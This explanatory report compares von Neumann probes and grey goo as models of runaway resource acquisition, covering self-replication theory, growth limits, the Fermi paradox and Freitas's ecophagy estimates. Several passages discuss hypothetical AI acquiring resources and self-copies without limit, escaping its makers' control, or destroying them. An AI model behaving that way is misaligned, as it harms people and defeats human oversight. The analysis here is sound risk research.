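# Self-Replicating Machines as a Model of Runaway Resource Acquisition by AI: Von Neumann Probes and Grey Goo Compared

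## What is a self-replicating machine, and why is it used to think about AI?

A self-replicating machine builds copies of itself using materials and energy from its surroundings. The copies can do the same, so one machine becomes two, then four, then eight. The broader term "replicator" covers anything that causes copies of itself to be made, including machines, organisms such as bacteria, and programs such as computer worms.

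Writers on AI risk often use two imagined replicators to picture an AI that acquires resources without limit. One is the von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from materials at its destination and sends them on to other stars. The other is grey goo, a mass of microscopic self-replicating machines that consumes the living world. In both cases, something very small ends up taking everything it can reach, even if nobody intended that. Both rest on the same theory, which the mathematician John von Neumann worked out in the late 1940s.

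### Von Neumann's design

Von Neumann wanted to know whether a machine could make another machine as complicated as itself. Machine tools suggested that it could not, since they are more complicated than the parts they make, and a machine that builds another seems to need a full plan of the other plus the rules for assembling it. But living things reproduce, and they have become more complicated over evolutionary time, which suggested that it could. He gave his answer in lectures in Princeton in June 1948 and in Illinois in December 1949. The lectures appear in his *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, which his colleague Arthur Burks completed from his notes and published in 1966, nine years after von Neumann's death.

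The machine in the lectures floats among an unlimited supply of loose parts. Burks, working from the notes and memories of the 1948 audience, listed eight kinds of part: four that handle signals, a rigid girder, a "muscle" that contracts, an organ that welds parts together and another that cuts them apart. Von Neumann left fuel for later. Out of such parts he assembled three working units and a description:

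- The constructor, A, takes a coded description of any machine X and builds X from the loose parts, using up the description as it goes.
- The copier, B, takes a description and produces duplicates of it. It does not follow the instructions written there.
- The controller, C, switches B and A on in turn. At the end it ties the new machine to a fresh description and cuts the pair loose.
- The description, written φ(X), is a chain of rigid pieces that works like a punched tape.

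The machine can copy itself when X is A + B + C and the tape φ(A + B + C) is attached to it. The controller starts the copier, which duplicates the tape. The constructor then builds a new A + B + C, destroying one of the tapes in the process. The controller attaches the remaining tape to the new machine and releases it. The result is a second (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C), identical to the first as it was at the start.

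Burks pointed out that with only two tapes, the parent gives its last one away and can never reproduce again, so the number of replicators cannot grow. If the copier makes three tapes, one goes into the construction, one goes to the offspring and one stays with the parent, which leaves two complete replicators.

A natural objection is that self-replication leads to an infinite regress. To build itself, the machine needs a complete description of itself. But the description is part of the machine, so it must contain a description of itself, and so on. Von Neumann met a concrete form of this problem in a later model, in which machines are patterns on a grid of cells. A machine that fills a rectangle of n cells needs a description of at least 2n + 12 cells, because the description uses a number and a punctuation mark for each cell of the machine. A machine of 1,000 cells would need a description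 of at least 2,012 cells, which would not fit inside the machine.

Von Neumann solved this problem by having the tape describe only A, B and C, and not itself. The offspring gets its own tape because the copier duplicates the parent's mark by mark, which a copier of fixed size can do for a tape of any length. The machine therefore uses the same tape twice, once as instructions to follow and once as text to copy. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in their survey of the field, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, call this double use the key to avoiding the paradox of self-reference. The reasoning is not circular, because von Neumann defined A, B and C to work for any X and only then chose A + B + C as the X.

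Von Neumann had the machine work from a tape rather than inspect itself because a working machine reacts when probed, and so changes during the inspection, while a tape stays unchanged. Cells turned out to follow a similar plan. In the parallel that Freitas and Merkle report, ribosomes (which build proteins) correspond to the constructor, the enzyme DNA polymerase to the copier, and DNA to the tape.

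Von Neumann then added a fourth unit, D, which can be any device. If the tape describes A + B + C + D, every new machine includes a D. A random change to the tape's description of D passes to later generations without harming reproduction, but a change to the description of A, B or C usually leaves the offspring unable to reproduce. D can also be a product that somebody wants, which makes the replicator useful. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter of Taylor and Dorin's history of the subject, traces the "maker-replicator", a self-reproducing machine that is also a general-purpose factory, to this design.

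Not everything that spreads is a self-replicating machine. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) gives the example of red dye diffusing through water, which nobody would call a self-replicating organism, and von Neumann himself worried about growing crystals. The boundary is still loose, and *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) describes the current notion of self-replication as "highly informal". This matters in practice for software, because a program that duplicates its own files needs only a copier. People have already built the computers that will run the duplicates. A machine that multiplies in the physical world also needs a constructor, which is far harder to make than a copier.

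### How replicators multiply, and why they stop

While nothing limits it, a population of replicators grows by the law

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

where N₀ is the number at the start, t is the time elapsed and T is the doubling time, the time the population takes to double. The engineer Eric Drexler gave the best-known example in his 1986 book *Engines Of Creation*. He imagined a microscopic replicator of a billion atoms that handles a million atoms a second, so that it copies itself in 1,000 seconds, a little over a quarter of an hour. If only the original machine made copies, there would be 36 of them after ten hours. If every copy also makes copies, ten hours is enough for 36 doublings, and 2³⁶ is more than 68 billion.

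If its atoms are about as heavy as carbon, one such machine has a mass of roughly 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, and about 138 doublings would bring the total to the mass of the Earth. That would take about 38 hours, which agrees with Drexler's figure of "less than two days". He added that the bottle of chemicals would have run dry long before then.

Feedstock is the material, energy or computing hardware that a replicator turns into copies or runs on, and it is always limited. If there is enough for K machines, unchecked growth from N₀ machines with a doubling time of T uses it up after T × log₂(K/N₀). Because this time grows only with the logarithm of the supply, a supply a thousand times larger allows only about ten more doublings, which take Drexler's machine less than three hours. The end is also abrupt, because about half the feedstock is still there one doubling time before it runs out.

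Replicators can run out of space before they run out of material. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle consider factories that spread over a flat surface such as the Moon's by placing copies next to themselves. Once a square factory has a neighbour on all four sides, it has no room for another copy, so only the factories at the edge can keep replicating. If the edge moves outward at a steady speed, the area behind it grows with the square of the time instead of doubling at regular intervals. Energy also limits growth, because sunlight falls on a given area at a fixed rate and can power only a fixed number of new copies per hour, however many machines are available to build them. Exponential growth therefore describes only the opening phase of replication, and anyone making a claim about a runaway has to specify how long that phase lasts. Freitas attempted this for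 grey goo in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000). He preferred the term "ecophagy", meaning the eating of an ecosystem, for what the goo would do.

Von Neumann's design leaves out a further limit, which is that real machines have to get their girders and switches from somewhere. He acknowledged that by starting from a stock of finished parts, one has "thrown half of the problem out the window", and perhaps the more important half. Engineers use the term "closure" for the share of its own parts, materials and energy that a self-replicating system can supply without outside help. Drexler compared mechanical replicators to rabbits, which can replicate but need vitamins they cannot make. A mechanical replicator might need computer chips in the same way, and he thought this dependence would help to keep it "on a firm leash".

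A factory that can produce 90 percent of its own mass needs a tonne from outside for every ten tonnes of new factory. At 99 percent, it needs a tonne for every hundred. But the imports must still double each time the factory doubles, so the supplier eventually limits how fast the factory can grow, and can stop its growth by withholding them. The factory escapes this dependence only if it can produce all of its own mass.

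### From Dyson's warning to grey goo

People feared such machines before there was a theory of them. Freitas and Merkle find writers worrying in the 1910s that machines might multiply and displace living things. They also quote Philip K. Dick's 1955 story "Autofac", in which a network of automatic factories keeps consuming the planet's minerals after a war because the survivors cannot tell it that the war is over. The factories expand to keep up deliveries, and in that respect the story is closer to present worries about AI than grey goo is.

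The physicist Freeman Dyson was one of the first scientists to raise the danger, in *The World, The Flesh and the Devil* (1972), a lecture at Birkbeck College in London. He expected people to learn, within the following century, to build an "egg machine" that would grow, given the right program, into an industrial complex of any size. It could build cities, launch spaceships or raise chickens. The lecture was hopeful, but one sentence warned that the technology, used unwisely, "offers a rapid road to ecological disaster". Dyson thought self-reproducing machines might end poverty. He expected them to play a modest part on Earth and a much larger one on the Moon, on Mars and among the asteroids, where they could use sunlight and rock without harming the Earth's ecology. He also assumed, without argument, that their programs "will remain always under human control".

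A von Neumann probe is a self-replicating machine that travels to other stars. It is named for its design, as von Neumann's own lectures dealt with abstract automata, not spacecraft. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (Hein and Baxter, 2018) describes a type of probe that would plan its own research at an unexplored star and could use local resources to make replicas for further stars. Because signals to Earth would take years, the probe could not wait for instructions and would need a capable AI on board. Such a probe is therefore already partly an AI, unlike grey goo.

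Drexler described the danger at the scale of molecules. He pictured tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" that outcompete real ones, spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust within days. He reported that people in the field called this the "gray goo problem", although the replicators need not be grey or gooey. The name was meant to convey that a replicator could outcompete living things and still be less valuable than a species of crabgrass.

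In the same chapter, Drexler named advanced AI as a second basic threat to life on Earth, alongside replicators. In his account, replicators are dangerous because they multiply fast and are hard to stop, whether or not they have goals, and a simple one has no intelligence at all. He wrote that AI systems might gather enough knowledge and power to displace humanity, "depending on their natures and their goals".

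### Copying as a built-in behaviour and copying as a means

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to get something else. A person who wants to see a sister abroad also wants a plane ticket, but would no longer want it if the sister came to visit instead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same instrumental goals. This is the instrumental convergence thesis, and the instrumental goal most relevant to this report is acquiring resources. If the thesis is right, an AI could seek resources and copies of itself without valuing either for its own sake.

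Von Neumann's diagram helps to show how different an AI with goals would be from grey goo. In his machine, the controller C runs the copying cycle whenever there are parts and a tape. *Dalek* (2026), a paper that adapts the design to AI agents, points out that the extra device D is inactive during construction and copying. In an AI with goals, the part that has the goals would take D's place and determine whether the copier runs at all.

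Grey goo and a goal-directed AI can look alike from outside, since both can produce a growing number of machines and use up feedstock. But copying is what drives grey goo's consumption, while for an AI it may be only a means of acquiring resources, so the two respond differently to interference. If grey goo's copying mechanism is disabled, its capacity to consume stops growing. An AI that can no longer copy itself might still buy, borrow, steal or build what its goal requires. An AI could also stop without interference, because it had met its goal or because further copies would use more resources than they brought in. Grey goo has no goal to meet.

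## How far and how fast could self-replicating probes spread, and why do we see none?

Drexler's imagined replicators grow in a bottle, surrounded by feedstock, but a von Neumann probe must travel between stars to reach its next supply, and each crossing takes decades at best. Even so, most estimates of how long such probes would take to fill the galaxy are far below its age of about ten billion years. Yet nobody has found a probe. Some writers conclude that no other civilisation exists to build one, and others have looked for evidence in this absence about where AI leads.

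### How one probe would copy itself

The radio astronomer Ronald Bracewell proposed in the early 1960s that civilisations might explore the galaxy with automatic messengers instead of radio signals. Freitas and Merkle credit Michael Arbib with suggesting, in 1974, that such probes could copy themselves. *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) presented the first detailed design, called REPRO. Freitas adapted it from Daedalus, a British Interplanetary Society design for an uncrewed ship that would fly past Barnard's star, about six light years away. Unlike Daedalus, REPRO has to stop at its destination to mine, so it must carry fuel for braking, and then more fuel to accelerate that fuel. Its launch mass is 10.7 million tonnes, roughly 200 times that of Daedalus. About 94 percent of this is fuel, and the payload is 1,000 tonnes.

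REPRO takes 51 years to reach Barnard's star. It accelerates for four years to 12 percent of the speed of light, coasts for 43 and brakes for four. It then goes into orbit around a small moon of a giant planet like Jupiter and lowers a 443-tonne package called SEED to the surface. SEED holds nine kinds of robot. Some dig ore, some refine it, and others make and assemble parts. Balloon-borne processing plants in the planet's atmosphere extract helium-3 and deuterium to fuel the next voyage.

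For 500 years the robots mostly make more robots, and SEED grows into a factory of 346,000 tonnes. That is about 780 times its original mass, an average of one doubling every 52 years. The factory then stops growing and spends another 500 years building and fuelling one new REPRO.

Freitas's plan delays the launch because SEED would need 390,000 years to build a starship if it started at once, with only the machines it had brought. Five centuries of growth first would cut the whole cycle to about 1,000 years. Another five centuries would produce a factory able to launch three probes every two years, and five centuries after that would produce one that used up the moon in 33 years. The exponential growth in this scheme therefore happens on the ground, between voyages.

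SEED also carries six memory stores, each with a description of the starship and the factory. A computer copies them for the next probe, much as von Neumann's copier duplicates the tape.

Freitas said he meant REPRO to show that such a probe is plausible, not to serve as a set of blueprints. Nobody had designed a starship of that size, so he scaled up the masses from Daedalus. Where he did not know what a component would be made of, he used the mix of materials that the United States consumed between 1972 and 1976. He also assumed a roughly tenfold improvement in space and manufacturing technology, and a SEED that can make every part it needs, including computers.

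REPRO's list of robots makes it look more like a mining town than an organism. The mathematician Barlow (2012), in *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*, made this a general point. People tend to picture a self-replicating machine as something like a bacterium, a single device that moves around and "somehow, almost magically" copies itself. Starting from present technology, he expected a group of machines with three parts:

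- (A) robots and small probes that explore and gather materials;
- (B) a slow assembler that turns the materials into components;
- (C) a large factory, built from those components, that makes more of A and B.

The starship carries only A and B. None of the machines can replicate alone, and Barlow used this for control. Later in the mission, most stars would get A without B, which would cut the number of full replications by a factor of about 1,000. The robots at those stars would explore, report back and eventually run out of fuel. He thought the machines would need great skill at narrow tasks, such as judging what an asteroid contains, but not human-level initiative. He also thought it might be wise to limit their intelligence.

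### Why travel sets the pace

Suppose a one-tonne probe can turn any matter it finds into copies of itself. The asteroid belt has a mass of about 2.4 × 10²¹ kilograms, enough for 2.4 × 10¹⁸ probes, which takes 61 doublings. The stars of a galaxy like ours have a mass of roughly 10⁴¹ kilograms, which takes 126 doublings, just over twice as many. On paper, a probe population that doubles every 52 years, as SEED does, would consume the asteroid belt in about 3,200 years and the galaxy's stars in about 6,600.

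The figure of 6,600 years for the galaxy is physically impossible. A probe moving at a tenth of the speed of light travels 660 light years in that time, and needs 500,000 years to cross 50,000 light years, about half the width of the galaxy. The doubling calculation gives the number of copies without accounting for how far away their feedstock is.

A better calculation starts from the number of stars that probes could have reached. If they leave home at speed v in all directions, then after time t they can have reached at most

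N(t) = (4/3)π × n × (vt)³

stars, where n is the number of stars per cubic light year. Barlow puts about 15,000 stars within 100 light years of Earth. At a tenth of light speed, probes could reach all of those in 1,000 years and about 120,000 stars in 2,000 years. The number is still growing quickly, but each doubling now takes longer than the last, because it adds 26 percent to the time elapsed. That is 260 years at year 1,000 and 520 years at year 2,000. Growth slows further once the sphere is wider than the galaxy's disc, which is about 1,000 light years thick. From then on the probes spread outward like a stain, and each doubling adds 41 percent to the time elapsed. At year 100,000 the next doubling takes 41,000 years.

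Probes also have to stop and build. Barlow gave a formula for the speed of the expanding front:

vₑ = h / (T + h/v)

Here h is the length of each hop, T is the time spent building at each stop and v is the speed of the ship. If ships travel at 1 percent of light speed, hop 100 light years at a time and spend 1,000 years building at each stop, each hop takes 10,000 years of travel. The front moves at ten elevenths of the ships' speed and crosses the galaxy in about ten million years. Instant construction would make the front only 10 percent faster.

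When ships are fast and hops are short, the speed of spread depends more on reproduction time than on travel time. REPRO would take 51 years to cover six light years and then 1,000 years to reproduce, so its front would advance at about 0.6 percent of light speed even though the ship cruises at 12 percent. Longer hops would speed up the front a great deal, but a better engine would hardly help.

Other estimates vary with these assumptions. Gizmodo's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox II* reports that Michael Hart, assuming ships at a tenth of light speed, calculated 650,000 years if they made no stops and two million if each colony had time to establish itself. Ellery (2022), in *The prospect of von Neumann probes*, gives about a million years and 24 generations for one scheme, and 18 million years for another in which slower ships explore a significant fraction of the galaxy. The physicist Frank Tipler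 allowed 300 million years, which is still only 3 percent of the galaxy's age.

Putting a probe at every star would take far less material than consuming the galaxy. Barlow's mission would need about 4 × 10¹¹ replicators, one per star, which takes only 39 doublings. If each were as massive as a fuelled REPRO, together they would have less than twice the mass of our asteroid belt. Barlow noted that the mission would use at most a handful of minor planets and comets in each system, so it would not need to "strip mine" the galaxy. Whether the probes would go on to use everything else depends on their instructions or goals, and can't be inferred from how fast they spread.

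### Launching to other galaxies

Barlow's probes move from star to star and reproduce at every stop. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) proposed doing nearly all the construction in one place and then sending probes directly to their destinations, including other galaxies. They pointed out that a long trip needs no more fuel than a short one, as long as the probe can survive it.

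Their argument rests on two assumptions about future technology. The first is that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature. Since living things replicate and think, self-replicating machines and AI should be possible within a few thousand years. The second is that any task that can be done can be automated. If so, the size of a project is no obstacle in itself, because machines can build the machines it needs.

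The energy comes from the Sun. Machines take Mercury apart and turn it into a Dyson swarm, a large group of mirrors and generators orbiting the Sun at Mercury's distance. Armstrong and Sandberg start with one square kilometre of solar panels. They assume that a third of the captured sunlight becomes usable energy, that a tenth of this energy goes into lifting material off the planet, that half of that material can be made into collectors, and that building the collectors and placing them in orbit takes five years.

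On those figures, the first square kilometre of collectors can lift about 33 kilograms a second. Over five years, that provides enough material for more than 600 square kilometres of new collectors, which then power the next round. Mercury is completely dismantled after 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass removed in the last four years.

Electromagnetic guns then launch the probes, with an assumed efficiency of 50%. Each probe carries a replicator and, in most versions, a rocket for braking on arrival. The choice of rocket determines how fast the probes can travel, and so how many galaxies they can reach before the expansion of the universe puts the rest out of reach.

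| Rocket for braking | Launch mass | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies in reach | Probes per galaxy | Launch time, 30-gram replicator | Launch time, 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
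| None | 1 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 40 | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The launch masses are for the 30-gram replicator. The version without a rocket suits only the most distant galaxies, because the expansion of the universe would remove much of the probe's speed before it arrived.

The "six hours" in the title is how long the whole swarm would have to supply power to the guns in the fusion case. The journeys would take up to billions of years. The figure also depends heavily on a replicator mass of 30 grams. Armstrong and Sandberg based that mass on an analogy with an acorn, which can weigh one gram and still grow into a factory for acorns. But an acorn lands in soil, with air and water around it, while the replicator would land on an asteroid. They took their upper limit of 500 tonnes from REPRO, whose parts Freitas had at least listed, and with that limit six hours becomes 11,400 years. This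 is still very short on a cosmic timescale, so their main conclusion holds.

They considered their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the most vulnerable. A probe at 99 percent of light speed would explode if it hit a dust grain of about 10⁻¹² kilograms, so they allow for 40 probes per galaxy. If large grains were ten times as common as they assumed, probes would have trouble getting beyond our local group of galaxies.

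In this scheme, all the exponential growth before launch takes place inside one solar system and lasts about three decades. Two or three generations of replicators are then enough to reach almost every reachable star, compared with about 1,000 generations in Barlow's plan. With so few generations, copying errors have less opportunity to accumulate.

### Why the missing probes count as evidence

If probes can spread this easily, their absence needs an explanation. The Fermi paradox, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, is the contrast between how easy spreading appears to be and the lack of any sign of aliens. It was Hart, however, who argued in 1975 that the absence of aliens on Earth means there are none in the galaxy.

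Tipler added self-replicating machines to Hart's argument in 1980, in "Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist". He reasoned that a species able to communicate between stars will have rockets at least as good as ours, and eventually computers good enough to run a universal constructor with about human intelligence. The expense of exploring billions of stars is then no longer an objection because, as Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) quotes him, the species needs to build only enough probes for one to succeed in copying itself, and the rest follow "with no further expense to the original species". If any such species had arisen more than 300 million years ago, its probes should be here. Since they are not, Tipler concluded that no such species had arisen. His later *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007) states the underlying assumption that an intelligent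 species will inevitably expand beyond its planet and, once it starts, never stop.

To reach his conclusion, Tipler had to assume that somebody would build the probes and that we would know if one were here. Freitas disputed the second assumption in the 1980s, arguing that probes which reproduced modestly would have no noticeable effect on the solar system. In *There Is No Fermi Paradox* (1985) he called the whole argument a sophism. He had a point about small probes, since nobody has searched the asteroids or most of the Moon closely enough to rule out an inactive machine. But nobody could overlook probes that consumed everything they reached. The asteroids and planets, including Earth, are still here, which is much better evidence against runaway replicators than against quiet ones.

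Tipler's readers soon warned of runaway replication. According to Science Frontiers, they objected in letters to *Physics Today* in 1982 that self-replicating probes would be "ravenous consumers of energy and materials" and might come to treat people as competitors. One correspondent remarked that humans were already self-reproducing, energy-hungry machines with a taste for exploration, and had invaded the Earth.

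Carl Sagan and William Newman used this worry to answer Tipler in 1983. Wiley (2011) sets out their reasoning in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*. A copying error might produce a probe that ignored the limits on its reproduction, and its descendants would turn all the matter in the galaxy into probes, including the builders' home. A wise civilisation would foresee this and never build the first probe. The absence of probes would then be evidence of prudence, and the galaxy could still be full of civilisations. Ellery calls this the grey goo argument, though Sagan and Newman made it three years before Drexler's book appeared.

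Tipler anticipated this objection in his 1980 paper. He accepted that a mutation could be dangerous, but argued that engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead and design the machine so that a faulty copy does not work at all. Wiley agrees, and adds that a probe worth sending would be intelligent enough to recognise defective offspring. Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand raised a different problem, that mutant probes might prey on the others and slow the expansion.

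Even if Sagan and Newman were right about the danger, their explanation works only if every civilisation in the galaxy's history has been prudent. Armstrong and Sandberg object to any solution of this kind because it assumes that all aliens, and all the groups within each alien society, want the same thing. They suggest that a religious or utopian minority might launch probes to settle the universe, and a persecuted one might do so to escape. A government might send "police probes" everywhere to stop anyone from escaping, or to forestall another civilisation it has never met.

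Wiley estimated how many probes should be in the solar system now. He multiplied the number of societies that have ever existed, counting colonies separately, by the fraction that send probes, the number of missions each undertakes and the fraction of the galaxy each mission reaches. His lowest values are 100,000 societies, a tenth of them sending probes, one mission each and 1 percent of the galaxy reached, which gives 100 probes. His highest values give 100 billion. Wiley regards these results as absurd, and anyone who believes in many civilisations has to explain why we see no probes. But the disputed input is the number of societies. With 1,000 societies and the other low values unchanged, the answer is one probe, and with ten societies it is probably none.

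Armstrong and Sandberg extend the puzzle to other galaxies. Probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies. At 99 percent of light speed and with a start five billion years ago, the number is 388 million. Happening to live in an empty galaxy therefore can't explain why we see no probes, because the neighbouring galaxies would have to be empty of expanding civilisations too.

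### Expansion that nobody sees coming

A civilisation might be expanding towards us without our being able to see it. Olson (2015), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, modelled what the universe would look like if a few civilisations expanded as fast as they could. Each begins at a random place and time and spreads as a sphere, with self-reproducing spacecraft at its outer surface. Some time after the spacecraft pass, large-scale engineering begins, and its waste heat becomes visible from far away. Olson assumes that the civilisations eventually convert between 1 and 5 percent of the universe's ordinary and dark matter into radiation.

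The faster such a bubble grows, the less warning anyone outside it gets. If an expansion starts a billion light years away, its first light takes a billion years to arrive, leaving aside the expansion of the universe itself. Probes at half the speed of light take two billion years, so astronomers here have a billion years to notice the expansion. Probes at 99 percent of light speed arrive only ten million years after the light. The warning is even shorter if the engineering starts long after the probes have passed.

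Olson thinks that, whether or not most civilisations expand, those that do will end up with nearly all the resources, because a single probe with good enough instructions is enough to start. Some might expand to increase their capabilities after reaching the limits of technology at home. He suggests that expansion could also start by accident, if somebody switches on a self-improving AI with a crude goal, such as "maximize performance", and without adequate safeguards, and the AI finds no reason to stop at the edge of its solar system or its galaxy.

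This possibility weakens the argument from prudence. Olson thought that Sagan and Newman had objected only to a special case, a probe with such primitive instructions that nobody would find it useful. But in his AI accident, such primitive instructions could arise without anyone wanting the result. A civilisation could refuse on principle to build self-replicating probes, yet still build an AI for use at home and lose control of it.

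Robin Hanson and colleagues use a similar picture in their "grabby aliens" model. They distinguish quiet civilisations, which stay small, from loud ones, which expand and change what they occupy. A species like ours can develop only in a region that no loud civilisation has yet taken over. Such a species is likely to see no expanding front, because most of those that would have seen one nearby have been overtaken or never had the chance to evolve. Our failure to see aliens is therefore weaker evidence that none exist than it seems.

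Their model assumes that loud civilisations are easy to see. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, questions this. He thinks the decisive step for a civilisation is the point at which AI can run and extend its industry beyond the home planet with little help. After that, sending probes is cheap. A ten-kilogram probe at 1 percent of light speed has a kinetic energy of 12.5 gigawatt-hours, about as much as the sunlight that falls on a square kilometre of collectors near the Earth in nine hours. He argues that a civilisation would gain from placing backups of its knowledge at other stars whenever

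pV > c

where p is the chance of a disaster that would destroy it at home, V is the value it places on surviving and c is the cost of the backups. Since c is tiny, he expects at least some civilisations to expand. He also expects them to do so quietly, with small machines that use little energy and make only two or three copies each, because an AI capable of long-term planning would see uncontrolled replication as a major risk.

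The inequality is too simple because it leaves out any danger that the probes themselves create, which was Sagan and Newman's concern, and assumes that a backup saves everything the civilisation values. Earlier in 2026, the astronomer Sergei Popov drew nearly the opposite conclusion, that once AI takes part in a civilisation's decisions, it may reject galactic expansion as a project driven by prestige and romance. Ivliev replies that what is rational depends on the goal, and that an AI with no interest in empires might still want backups.

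Ivliev concludes from the lack of any probe here that probably no old and stable civilisation with self-extending industry has ever arisen close enough to reach us. He acknowledges that his proposal is hard to test, because quiet expansion looks much like no expansion. Surveys have found no galaxy where most of the starlight has obviously been turned into waste heat, but this is evidence only against conspicuous expansion. A careful search of the Moon and the asteroids would be a better test.

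### What the empty sky implies about runaway AI

Economists and philosophers call whatever prevents lifeless matter from giving rise to civilisations that spread among the stars the "Great Filter". AI is an obvious candidate. Michael Garrett, whom Ivliev discusses, has proposed that advanced AI may destroy or destabilise civilisations before they establish themselves on more than one planet. If this usually happens, the lack of any sign of other civilisations would be a reason to think that we face the same danger.

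An AI disaster could explain why we see no probes only if the AI did not go on to expand through space. An AI that destroyed its makers and then acquired resources without limit, as in Olson's accident, would build probes and collect starlight for the same reasons as any other expander, and it would be at least as visible. If such AIs were common, we should expect to see their effects, or not to be here at all.

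An AI could explain the silence only if nothing spread afterwards. It might destroy its makers and then break down because it could not maintain its own power stations, or it might have a goal it could fully achieve on one planet. It might also spread as quietly as Ivliev's probes, but then it would not be a runaway. Armstrong and Sandberg add that extinction would have to happen reliably before the first probes leave. They think a civilisation could go from acquiring the dangerous technologies to launching probes in as little as a few decades, and they doubt that every civilisation would fail within that time.

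It would be a mistake to infer from this that runaway AI is impossible or even unlikely. Suppose that n civilisations within reach of us have built advanced AI, and that each independently had a chance p of producing an AI that expanded without limit. The chance that none of them did is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If n is 1,000 and p is 1 percent, this comes to about one in 23,000, so an empty sky would be strong evidence that p is below 1 percent. If n is zero, the sky is empty whatever p is. Ivliev cites work by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who argue that we know so little about how often life and intelligence arise that we could easily be alone in the observable universe. If we are alone, the empty sky is no evidence of what AI would do here. The selection effect in Hanson's model weakens the inference further, because regions where an AI did expand would contain few observers to see it.

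Our failure to see probes has even less bearing on a runaway that never leaves its solar system. Barlow's formula limits how fast replicators can take over a galaxy, but not their growth around the star where they begin, where distances are short and doubling can continue until the feedstock runs out. Armstrong and Sandberg's scheme uses up Mercury to build a swarm of solar collectors before launching the first probe. A complete swarm at Mercury's distance would also block the sunlight that now reaches the Earth, so people here would be in danger long before anyone at another star could notice.

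## How would grey goo work, and what limits it?

Grey goo would start out surrounded by raw material, whereas a von Neumann probe has to cross light years to reach more. The main limits on grey goo are therefore chemistry and heat rather than distance.

In 1986, Drexler warned that self-replicating machines could outcompete living things. Besides omnivorous "bacteria", he imagined artificial "plants" that could displace real ones with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the time, filling the living world with foliage that nothing could eat. Like an invasive species, such machines would win by turning the same light and food into offspring faster than their rivals. Drexler doubted that anyone could stop them without preparation, since people already had trouble controlling viruses and fruit flies.

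Bill Joy's essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), published in *Wired* magazine, brought the fear to a much wider public. Joy was the co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a computer company. He had enjoyed Drexler's book in the 1980s, but physicists later persuaded him that the technology might never work. When a colleague told him in 1999 that electronics built from single molecules had become practical, he reread the book and was dismayed by how little he remembered of its warnings.

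Joy grouped nanotechnology with genetic engineering and robotics because the products of all three could copy themselves. "A bomb is blown up only once—but one bot can become many," he wrote. He thought a self-copying program could at worst disable a machine or a network, while these technologies could do great damage in the physical world. He added that grey goo could come from "a simple laboratory accident". That last phrase is Joy's, although Freitas printed it as part of a quotation from Drexler.

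### What the machine would need

Freitas answered within weeks in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, the first attempt to put numbers on the danger. Freitas thought an accident highly unlikely, because a machine that could live on any organism would take a long and deliberate effort to design. Freitas and Merkle later quoted a list, from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, of five things that grey goo would have to fit into one tiny package:

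- a way of moving through the environment;
- a thin shell to keep out stray chemicals and ultraviolet light;
- a complete set of blueprints, with computers to interpret them;
- a metabolism that breaks down whatever it meets into simple feedstock;
- a fabricator that builds new machines from that feedstock.

Grey goo would need a shell to survive outdoors and a metabolism to make its own parts. Von Neumann's machine could do without these because it floated among finished parts.

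Grey goo would consume living matter, which supplies both carbon and energy. Freitas assumed that the machines would consist largely of diamond-like carbon. Carbon makes up about 23 percent of living matter by weight, but only 0.03 percent of the Earth's crust. Rock is also a poor fuel. The natural radioactivity in a cubic metre of rock gives off less than a millionth of a watt, while published designs for nanomachines need at least 100,000 watts per cubic metre of machinery. The living matter on an average square metre of land holds about 100 million joules, at least ten times the energy of the visible sunlight that reaches it in an eight-hour day. The air has plenty of oxygen for burning this matter, since burning all of it worldwide would use only about 0.5 percent of the supply.

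Freitas also considered machines made of silicon, aluminium and iron, which could grow on bare rock using sunlight. Even if they covered all the land on Earth and captured 30 percent of the visible light, they would need about 2.6 years to equal the mass of all living things.

### From two hours to several months

The smallest machine Freitas thought plausible has about 70 million atoms and a mass of 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms, close to that of the smallest viable cell. He estimated that it could copy itself in 100 seconds. The fastest bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes, and they can digest only certain foods. To find how long such machines would take to consume the living world if nothing held them back, he used the formula

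M(t) = M₀ × e^(t/τ)

where M₀ is the mass of the first machine, M(t) is the total mass after time t, and τ is the replication time. The world's living matter has a mass of about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, and its carbon could supply about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of machines. Getting there from a single machine takes 76 replication times, or 7,600 seconds, which is a little over two hours.

The formula has e where the usual doubling law has 2 because it assumes that each part of an unfinished copy starts working as soon as that part is complete. If copies start working only when they are finished, the same growth takes 109 doublings and about three hours. Freitas then considered what would slow this growth.

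**Distance.** Machines this small could travel at about 10 metres a second, roughly the speed of the wind. If they start from N evenly spaced places, the time they need to cover the Earth is at least

t = √(4πR²/N) / v

where R is the Earth's radius and v is their speed. From a single place this takes nearly four weeks. From 10,000 places it takes about six hours, and from a million it takes about 40 minutes. Distance would therefore slow an accident, which starts in one place, far more than an attack by someone who had scattered the machines in advance.

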